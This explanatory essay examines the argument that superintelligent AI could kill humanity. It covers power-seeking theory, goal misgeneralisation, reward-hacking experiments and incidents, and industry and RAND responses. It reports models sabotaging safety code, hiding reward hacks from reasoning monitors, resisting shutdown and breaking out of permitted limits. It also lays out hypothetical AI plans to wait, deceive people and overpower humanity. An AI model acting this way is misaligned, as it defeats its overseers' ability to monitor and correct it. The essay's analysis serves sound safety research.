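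The theorem describes agents that act optimally in simplified environments, but real trained systems rarely act optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to many other kinds of decision-maker, if changing a parameter can redirect them towards different outcomes. But according to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the prediction of power-seeking holds for trained systems insofar as they optimise the reward function used in training.

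A larger gap is that the result covers "most" reward functions, but developers do not pick one at random, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, and training need not produce a random goal. David Thorstad, the critic of the intelligence explosion, illustrates this point with his own preferences in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of reordering those preferences would make him a criminal, but it doesn't follow that he came close to becoming one.

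Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how the designer sets up the options. He replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If the toy case had ten such states instead of one, staying on would be best only 3 times in 13, or 23% of the time. If a sensible agent would see all ten as much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent would do, and this applies to the original three-in-four figure too.

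The toy case therefore can't be used to estimate how likely a real AI system is to resist being switched off. It does show that staying on better serves most of the goals an agent could have, when staying on carries no penalty. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at others' expense, and say they don't yet understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

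### How strong is the pull towards power?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow challenges the claim in Bostrom's 2014 book that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence. He grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires would be drawn at random from all possible desires, and finds that this would bias it in only three ways: towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later.

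The third bias, the one in the toy case, favours options that lead to more decisions. Gallow points out that this is not the same as favouring survival. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it lives. Other things being equal, the bias favours roulette, because it can lead to more decisions. A bias can also make an agent more likely to do something without making it likely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

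He also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him achieve his aims, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because it would take time and he might fail. Such drawbacks make a large difference in the toy case too. If values range evenly from 0 to 1 and staying on lowers the agent's payoff by 0.25, staying on is best only half the time, down from three-quarters.

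Philosophers disagree about the second bias. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because dropping a goal is not a failure to pursue it. If that is right, rationality doesn't require an AI to resist developers who want to correct it, though it could still resist. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a more basic difficulty. The convergence argument assumes an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and the paper finds the existing accounts inadequate.

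*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the thesis. Tarsney measures power by the range of outcomes an agent can bring about and how probable it can make them. If one option widens that range in every direction, an agent that maximises expected value will choose it whatever its goals are, as long as it prefers some outcomes to others. The agent would even accept a small risk to get that option.

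Real options are seldom so easy to compare, because most of them make some outcomes possible and rule out others. An agent that finds nearly every outcome excellent mainly wants the power to prevent a few bad ones, while an agent that finds nearly every outcome worthless wants the power to bring about the few it likes. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what agents will choose without some information about their goals.

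This problem shrinks as power becomes nearly absolute, because being able to bring about any outcome at will is at least as good as any other position, whatever the goal. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence may predict little about AI systems in a world of many rivals, where even the strongest cannot hope for total control. It predicts much more about a system with a good chance of near-absolute power, unless that system already expects to do very well without it or the attempt would set back its goals badly.

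The second premise therefore depends partly on the fourth. If no AI system could overpower humanity, trying to would be a poor way to achieve almost any goal. A system that could do it easily would have a much stronger reason to try. Tarsney does not argue that real systems will have anything like random goals, and accepts that training might give them values that make them uninterested in power.

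### How training could produce the wrong goal

Developers train today's leading AI systems by letting them act, scoring what they do, and using an algorithm to adjust their internal settings so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Developers do not write goals directly into a system, so any goals it ends up with are whichever ones happened to produce behaviour that scored well.

This can go wrong if the score measures the wrong thing. Thorstad collects examples from the research literature. In one, researchers wanted a system to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it according to how high the top of the red block was when the system let go. The system learned to stand the red block on end and let it fall. Another agent, rewarded for reducing the number of tomatoes that looked unwatered, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them.

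An AI can also score well in training while learning a goal its developers didn't intend, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to pursue the keys as well. When it was put in an environment with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Two different goals can produce the same behaviour, and so the same score, throughout training. The difference shows only when the situation changes, which for a powerful system could be when it first has a chance to take control.

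The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines developers telling a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It gives everyone tumours, because that is the fastest way to run medical trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that was already well behind the best when he wrote. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He argues that modern systems understand instructions far too well to make the mistake Russell describes, that varied training makes goals less likely to generalise badly, and that no known failure comes close to the scale needed to support the extinction argument.

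This is a good reply to the fear of a machine that takes every order literally, but a weaker one to the fear of a machine that understands perfectly what people want and pursues different goals. GPT-4o's answer shows that it can recognise a moral reason, but not whether a more powerful system would act on one. A system that intended harm would also have a motive to give the right answer. But the possibility of deception is not evidence of deception, and defenders of the premise still have to show that training is likely to produce dangerous goals. Experiments on current models offer some evidence, and are equally relevant to whether developers could find and correct such goals in time.

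### Wanting some resources and wanting everything

Some misalignment is almost certain, but very little of it need be dangerous. Thorstad gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea, which is misaligned but not dangerous. He makes a similar point about power. Most people pursue money, but far fewer would rob a bank for it, and almost nobody tries to rule the world. An argument that AI systems will want *some* power doesn't show that they will go to such extremes. To threaten humanity, a system has to want so much power that getting it would ruin everyone else, and care too little about the damage to hold back.

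Bostrom argues that a superintelligence might seek far more resources than people do. People stop partly because acquiring more takes effort and brings them less and less benefit. Advanced technology could make the effort tiny, since a single self-copying probe could begin settling other star systems. Even a modest goal might then have no natural stopping point. A system with the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips could use spare resources to check that it had made 32, and then check again. Each check would be worth less than the last, but the system would continue as long as it had no better use for those resources.

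A system that cared about anything the extra checks would destroy would have a reason not to run them. On one simple calculation, even a slight concern for humans would be enough to keep us alive. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. Suppose that a system values its main project in proportion to the share of the Sun's light it captures, and values human survival at a millionth of what it would gain by capturing all of it. Leaving Earth its sunlight would then be worth about 2,000 times as much to the system as using that light for its project.

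The calculation changes if people are a threat. Suppose the system values their survival at a millionth of its whole project, and leaving them free to act carries a 1 in 100,000 chance that they wreck that project, for instance by building a rival AI. The expected loss is then ten times the value it places on their survival. It would be better off killing them, unless it could disarm or confine them using few enough resources. Early on, Earth might hold most of the resources within the system's reach, so sparing it then would mean giving up much more.

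The concern would also have to be for the right thing. A system that valued human conversation might be satisfied with simulated people, and one that valued human survival might keep a small population in conditions nobody would choose. Slight concern for humans is therefore more likely to prevent extinction than disempowerment, since a powerful system would usually have to give up less to keep some people alive than to leave humanity in charge. Anyone who predicts extinction from a system's goals has to argue either that the system would have no such concern or that the concern would be too weak to outweigh what it would give up by sparing people.

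## Could developers make it safe, or stop in time?

The third premise of the extinction argument is that developers may fail to align a superintelligence, or to stop in time. Failure is clearly possible, since nobody has yet shown how to align a superintelligence. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) makes the best-known case that failure is also probable.

### The case for a single attempt

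The book's title leaves out a condition of its thesis. In a passage that the legal and security site Lawfare quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like today's understanding of AI. They don't claim that a safe superintelligence is impossible, but they think the field is nowhere near knowing how to build one and that companies will try anyway.

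Their argument starts from the fact that AI systems are "grown, not crafted", meaning that developers train them instead of writing goals into them. A programmer who finds a fault in ordinary software can usually trace it to particular lines and rewrite them. Engineers mostly don't understand what the billions of numbers inside a language model do. If the model misbehaves, they can train it further and see whether its behaviour changes, but they can't look up the faulty goal and correct it.

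Safety methods that work on weak systems may fail on strong ones. As with goal misgeneralisation, a dangerous goal may have no visible effect until a system is strong enough to act on it.

More testing doesn't remove this problem. Suppose a company gives a model 10,000 chances to misbehave and it never does. By a standard statistical rule, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate of misbehaviour is below about 3 in 10,000, but only in situations like the ones it tested. Developers can't test a model with a real chance to seize control of the world. They can only imitate one, and a superintelligence might recognise the imitation.

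Finally, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody would survive the first failure to correct it, whereas engineers could make aircraft safe by investigating crashes. They compare alignment to three kinds of engineering that leave less room for error: space probes, which nobody can repair after launch; nuclear reactors, which can run out of control faster than operators can react; and computer security, in which an opponent looks for the one flaw the designers missed. On this view, developers have to get a superintelligence right the first time, using methods they could test only on weaker systems.

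AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) calls loss of control the "default outcome" of building superhuman AI. That claim is about premise 3, and the book's conclusion that everyone would die requires further arguments.

### Would there be more than one chance?

In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Collier objects that the single-attempt argument depends on a sudden jump in capability. If AI improves continuously, even fairly quickly, developers will see slightly weaker systems fail before they build a superintelligence. The book gives the idea of a sudden jump only two sentences, in its introduction. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of the review that his arguments don't depend on such a jump. Collier disagrees, and thinks that without a sudden jump it doesn't follow that doom is certain or that every safety plan will fail.

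Each of them is partly right. Even if progress is gradual, some system will be the first able to overpower humanity, and nobody will have tested it in that position before. Gradual progress makes the previous system a better guide to how this one will behave, because the two are more alike. It also makes a clumsy, failed attempt to take control more likely, and such an attempt would be a valuable warning. But a system slightly too weak to succeed would have a reason to wait if it could predict that it would fail. Developers would then get a second chance only if they could detect its goals while it was still behaving well.

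Collier also argues that the "grown, not crafted" point matters less to the argument than it seems to. Yudkowsky already expected AI to have alien and uncontrollable values in 2006, though he assumed then that programmers would write AI systems by hand. And systems grown from human writing might take on human values and habits of thought. Their faults so far have been easy to understand. Chatbots flatter people, for example, because flattery keeps people using the product. Developers have also made progress with some of these faults. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot became notorious for jealous outbursts under a persona called Sydney. By the time of the review, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users and very rarely showed them such open hostility.

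Collier objects that Yudkowsky and Soares treat facts about current AI as evidence when those facts suggest danger, but as irrelevant when they suggest safety. This is a fair criticism of how the book argues, but it doesn't settle whether current safety techniques will keep working. Collier accepts that they might not work on more capable, autonomous systems.

Other reviews dispute different steps. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* objects to premise 4. It argues that the weakest step is the claim that a superintelligence could become powerful enough to kill everyone, and it expects people to keep control much more easily than the book suggests. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* calls the case "a daisy chain of thought experiments" and asks for extraordinary evidence. This objection is strong against the certainty in the book's title but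 much weaker against the claim that developers may fail, because nobody can supply direct evidence about a machine that doesn't exist.

### Can each generation help align the next?

The main alternative to getting everything right at once is gradual correction. Developers align a system only a little more capable than the ones they already understand, then test it, release it and fix the faults that appear. They use the improved system to help check its successor, for instance by writing tests and reading far more of its output than people could. If the successor passes, it helps with the one after that. The plan relies on work being easier to check than to do, so that a weaker system can supervise a somewhat stronger one.

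OpenAI has long favoured a version of this approach. But its *How we think about safety and alignment* warns against assuming "alignment by default" and describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future ones. A fault that one generation of models misses could also pass to the next, which would then check its own successor.

To illustrate the disagreement with invented numbers, suppose ten generations of AI separate today's systems from superintelligence, and each has a 2% chance of a disastrous flaw that nobody catches in time.

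| How the 2% risk changes | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| It stays the same in every generation | 18% after ten generations |
| It halves with each generation, because safety methods improve | Just under 4% after ten generations |
| It doubles with each generation, because flaws become harder to find | 82% after only six generations |

All three rows describe gradual progress and start from the same small risk. They differ in whether safety methods improve faster than the problem gets harder.

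Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, doubts that the good case will last. He thinks AI development has already had several sudden changes and will have more, and that many current trends in how models behave would reverse once models are capable enough, perhaps without warning. If so, developers could spend years in the second row and then end up in the third.

### What experiments on current models show

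*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that training can have unforeseen effects on a model's values. The researchers further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without mentioning them. The examples had nothing to do with ethics or power. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions, mostly unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including statements that AI should enslave people. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

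In a control experiment, the examples contained the same flawed code, but the user had asked for it to teach a security class. The effect almost disappeared, so the flawed code alone was not the cause. The model seems to have learned the apparent ill intent of an assistant that hides flaws from its users, and then shown it in other settings. *Nature* published a later version in January 2026, in which the most affected model gave misaligned answers in as many as half of cases.

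This is good evidence that developers can't yet predict how narrow training will generalise. We can't infer much from it about how often training causes such harmful changes by accident, since the researchers chose both the harmful examples and the questions that brought the effect out. The change was also easy to see in GPT-4o's answers. A superintelligence might generalise better or worse from its training, and its answers might not reveal the result.

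Follow-up work gives some support to both sides. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2025), from OpenAI, reports a pattern of activity inside the model that corresponded to a "toxic persona" and predicted the bad behaviour. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. At least in the models studied, developers could find the fault and fix it with little extra training.

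MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied something closer to ordinary training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. "RL" stands for reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring what it does. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score by a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. The researchers gave a model information about such shortcuts and trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic actually used. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to behave badly in ways it hadn't been trained to. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time.

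Standard safety training then made the model behave well in conversation but not when it worked as an agent. This is a small, present-day example of what Yudkowsky and Soares fear, a method that works where developers test it and fails elsewhere. One of the remedies the team found was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared, apparently because it no longer learned to associate cheating with being a bad actor. The team could compare remedies because they could retrain the model as often as they liked, which might not be possible with a superintelligence that had escaped control.

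### Can developers see what a model intends?

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check this text, often with the help of other models, for signs of cheating or more serious misbehavior. Training can easily spoil this evidence, as Google's 2026 work on its Gemini 4 Argon model shows. Google examined a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for reward hacking had been applied by mistake to the written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

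During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% figure is a fair measure of hacking, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2). In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was probably the cause, although this compares only two small runs.

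The model need not have planned to deceive anyone, because training favoured reasoning that didn't mention the shortcut. But a developer who relied on the written reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking while it grew. For this reason, Google avoids penalising what models write in their reasoning, according to Dragan and Popa (2026) in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. They also found that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

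That result is reassuring, but it covers only one model in one set of tests. How far it applies to later systems depends on whether they reveal as much in their reasoning and whether they can tell a test from real use. As a warning about tests in general, Cheng notes that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, turned out to be unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody outside Google knew this when the model came out because the relevant test didn't exist yet.

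Researchers have also found that, in tests, some models interfere with attempts to shut them down. During 2026, AI agents at several companies acted without permission, and in the worst case they attacked outside computer systems. These findings and incidents show that current training does not reliably keep models within the limits people set. They don't show that the models have a lasting wish for power, and we can't infer from them whether a superintelligence would have one.

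More than 100 experts, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February. They concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to escape human control for good, but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. Experts disagreed widely about how likely such a loss of control was. Models had also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

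Their reassurance was about capability, so it weakens as capability grows, and the report was written before the following summer's models and incidents. The warning about tests will probably remain valid for longer, because more capable models should be better at recognising tests. Together, the experiments support the "may" in premise 3 quite strongly. Developers don't fully control what their models learn. But they have found many of these faults themselves and fixed some, so the experiments don't support the claim that failure is nearly certain.

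### Why one company is unlikely to stop alone

Developers who can't make a system safe could still decide not to build it. This is hard because a company that stops bears most of the losses itself, while everybody shares the benefit.

Suppose five companies are trying to build superintelligence, and each has an independent 2% chance of losing control of it. The chance that at least one loses control is 9.6%. If one company quits, it gives up its business, and the chance falls only to 7.8%. The reduction would be even smaller if its customers, investors and staff moved to the other four and sped them up. If all five stopped, this risk would disappear, so each company could sincerely prefer a joint halt to a race and still refuse to halt alone.

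Companies also tend to think they are more careful than their rivals. If a company has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and a rival with a 3% chance would take its place, leaving the field makes the world less safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) makes a version of this argument for Anthropic, the company he runs. He says that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. Companies can't all be safer than their rivals, though one of them may be most of the time.

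Companies can show restraint despite competition. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after one of its agents broke out of its permitted limits. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and used it to argue for shared rules that would stop cautious companies from falling behind. However, a temporary pause after an incident is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up superintelligence, so it is weak evidence about whether a company would give up superintelligence alone.

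Rivalry between countries adds another reason to keep going. Many Americans in the industry fear that if their companies slow down, Chinese ones will overtake them. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* partly answers this fear by arguing that an American slowdown would slow Chinese companies too. Chinese companies train some of their models on the output of American ones, and might also steal American algorithms, so they would have less to copy or steal. This argument works only while the Chinese companies are behind, and it doesn't imply that they would stop.

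### The calls to slow down in September 2026

Amodei published his essay on 12 September 2026, days after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over safety. He gave two reasons for companies to improve AI more slowly. The first was that progress had become drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems. The damage was small, but he thought that a more capable group of agents that was similarly misaligned could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

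The evidence for the first reason varies between companies. METR's estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up on well-defined tasks at Anthropic supports it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI had automated some parts of AI research and development but was not significantly accelerating it from end to end.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, every leading company would give independent evaluators employee-level access so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, though he noted that some forms of cooperation would be legally difficult without government support. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify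 compliance. He did not propose halting training or technical progress.

He also explained why he had seen little point in a pause in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so using them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he called current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment.

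How much a slowdown would help therefore depends on who is right about the single attempt. If today's models resemble a future superintelligence closely enough, extra time to study them would help a lot. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the two to differ in the ways that matter, in which case a year or two of research on current models would achieve much less.

Other company leaders responded quickly. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that xAI founder Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" and that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told employees the company was considering slowing development. The week before, OpenAI had delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen its safeguards.

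### OpenAI's proposed limits and Anthropic's reply

A shared limit needs a shared measure. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. If a model assigns probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ to the *n* tokens that actually come next in a text, then

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*, and perplexity = *e*^loss.

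A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. If the probability rises to one in three, the loss falls to 1.10 and the perplexity to 3. Lower numbers mean better predictions. Under a limit, companies could not go below some value until they had met a safety condition.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Companies would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do, the ability that Google's accidental penalty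 damaged.

Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They also conceded more than premise 3 of the extinction argument usually claims, writing that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Solving alignment might therefore keep a superintelligence from being hostile and still leave people unable to direct it.

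Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't set a value for the first limit, say who would check that companies keep to it, or include a penalty for those that don't. Without these it is a statement of intent, and a company that doubted its rivals would comply would still have the reasons to race described above.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

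The first is that loss leaves out what a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

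The second drawback is that companies could easily cheat by changing their training methods so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as capable. The third is that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment shows how that can happen, because their model began to misbehave more widely after it was trained on tasks that rewarded cheating.

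Kaplan would therefore also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026) likewise thinks, in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, that AI's share of the work of building new models and people's ability to monitor these systems deserve at least as much attention as measures of performance. These quantities relate more directly to the danger than perplexity does, but they are harder to define and to compare between companies. Mowshowitz (2026) thinks, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that perplexity is a good candidate for one of several measures.

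Whichever measure companies choose, outsiders will need to check it, and competition makes that harder too. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has offered to publish figures on AI's share of its research, the oversight of its agents and its use of computing power. But when METR assessed the company in October, Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Pachocki faced the same choice over OpenAI's perplexity figures, and published them because he thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed the help to competitors.

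## Could an AI system kill everyone?

Even if developers build a misaligned superintelligence and don't stop in time, the extinction argument still depends on its last two premises, that the system could overpower humanity (premise 4) and that everyone would then die (premise 5). An AI disaster could kill billions of people without making either premise true, if the survivors remained in charge.

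Public accounts often leave out the fifth premise. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes attacks with biological or chemical weapons, and cyberattacks that cripple infrastructure. None of these attacks would kill everyone unless something else killed the survivors. Sienicki and Sienicki say in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) that an argument for extinction has to explain why attempts to intervene, survive and adapt would all fail.

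### Why the last survivors are the hardest to kill

People live in almost every climate, and some communities have little contact with the rest of the world. A disaster that spreads through trade and travel may miss a remote island, and people warned in time can isolate themselves. Shelters with stored food could protect others until the worst had passed.

| Share of people killed | Survivors, out of 8.2 billion |
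|---|---|
| 10% | 7.4 billion |
| 90% | 820 million |
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. If so, a disaster could kill all but one person in a million and still leave enough survivors. If the 8,200 survivors in the bottom row were spread evenly over the land, each would have an area about the size of Kuwait, and they might never meet. But survivors would probably live in groups, because whatever saves one person on a remote island is likely to save the neighbours too.

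Humanity might not recover even if some people survived the disaster. The survivors would have less food, medicine and industry, and the next natural catastrophe could kill them all. Extinction could therefore come long after the event that made it likely.

### RAND's three scenarios

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND published in May 2025, examines whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. Vermeer led the team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician who were all sceptical about the danger. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and they counted only the death of every human being as extinction. They looked at how an AI might exploit nuclear war, engineered disease and climate change, which people already see as threats to the species.

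They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's warheads, about 12,000, the explosions could not reach everyone. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not contaminate all usable farmland.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as saying that the team could not determine whether engineered disease was a likely extinction risk but could not rule it out. Vermeer calls it a plausible extinction risk. The main obstacle to killing everyone this way is that isolated communities would shut themselves off. An AI would have to reach them separately while the people who maintained its power supply and data centres were dead or dying.

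Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, even if an AI accelerated it, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a large enough release could leave nowhere habitable. The team said this was a true extinction threat and could falsify their hypothesis, but that it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

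In all three scenarios, they concluded, an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't notice what it is doing
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

Vermeer thinks an extinction attempt would fail if the AI lacked even one of these. He also thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI that had them all, perhaps without meaning to.

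The study is good evidence that extinction would be very difficult to cause by known methods. It doesn't show that extinction is impossible, since one scenario survived the team's scrutiny and the team could not rule out another. On whether AI will one day kill us all, Vermeer says it is "not absurd to say it could". He opposes shutting down AI development over that possibility, because people care a great deal about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain.

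### What if the AI is patient?

The obstacles RAND identified are greatest for an AI that attacks while it still depends on people. A system that waited could remove that dependence first. Over years or decades, it might help design automated power stations, factories and repair robots, which people would pay for because they were useful. It could also combine several methods of attack, as the RAND team acknowledged, so that each one reached people the others had missed.

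The survivors' advantages would then help them less. Shelters let people outlast a disaster, but they offer little protection from an opponent that stays in control and can search for decades. The more completely an AI has overpowered humanity, the more easily it could kill the last survivors, but the less reason it would have to, since a few thousand people on islands would hardly threaten it. Premise 5 then depends mostly on the system's goals, including whether it cares about people even slightly, which could be enough to make sparing them worthwhile.

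### Can anyone test an appeal to unknown means?

Another reply to RAND is that a superintelligence might use means nobody has thought of. People who make this argument often compare it to chess, where a beginner can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win. On this view, a list of known weapons is a poor guide to what a superintelligence could do, just as a list of threats drawn up in 1850 would have left out nuclear weapons.

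No study could refute this claim as it stands, because a defender can always answer that the AI would do something else. The opposite claim, that there are no unknown means of killing everyone, is just as hard to test. The possibility of unknown means is therefore a good reason not to put the chance of extinction at zero, but we can't use it to judge whether the chance is 1% or 90%.

Some of the argument's assumptions can still be examined. Almost any method, known or unknown, requires a way to act on the physical world and a way to stop people from interfering. A new technology would usually also need physical experiments, which take time and may attract attention. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest measuring narrower things, such as how often operators detect dangerous behaviour while they can still respond, how often their intervention works, and how well essential services recover after a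 disruption. Results from current systems might not apply to a superintelligence. But if operators got steadily worse at detecting and stopping dangerous behaviour, that would be a reason to worry more about methods they had not foreseen.

### Extinction as a side effect

RAND's first condition, that the AI must have the objective of causing extinction, is the easiest to dispute. A system with some other goal might knowingly use land, energy or the atmosphere in a way that left people unable to survive.

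Waste heat is a simple example, because nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. People use about 20 terawatts of power, while Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If machines running on a source such as nuclear fusion released as much heat as Earth absorbs from the sun, the planet would warm by roughly 50°C, and feedbacks such as extra water vapour would add much more. If energy use doubled every year from today's level, it would reach that point in less than 13 years. At 3% growth a year, it would take almost 300.

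The example shows that nobody has to want extinction for it to happen, but other things would have to go wrong too. People would have to be unable to stop the growth, so premise 4 would already have to be true. The system would also have to accept a hot planet, although computers are easier to run in the cold and the system might prefer to build in space.

The RAND team concluded that none of its scenarios could happen by accident. This doesn't contradict the argument from side effects, because the AI in the team's climate scenario has to hide its actions from people who could stop it, and a system that had already taken control would not need to.

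### Is intelligence the same as power?

All these replies depend on the assumption that an AI has gained, or could gain, enormous power. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute that assumption in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, and argue that people should treat AI like these powerful general-purpose technologies and not as an impending superintelligence.

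Narayanan and Kapoor's central distinction is between capability, which is doing well at tasks, and power, which is the ability to change the world. Power also requires things like money, equipment, legal authority and other people's cooperation. A system could design an excellent drug and still need a laboratory to make it, patients to test it on and a regulator to approve it. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish explains that the superintelligence view treats greater capability as leading more or less inevitably to greater power, while Narayanan and Kapoor don't.

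In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that many of the limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external to those systems", so an AI can't overcome them by improving its own design. They therefore don't think self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, which they regard as incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. The words "and should be" make their claim partly a recommendation, because the limits hold only if people maintain them.

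They also expect the world to change slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan divides the path from invention to widespread use into four stages. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, early users learn what to do with them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit. The guide gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology even though the failure to modernise is very costly. On this account, harm happens when people deploy AI, so every stage gives them another chance to prevent it.

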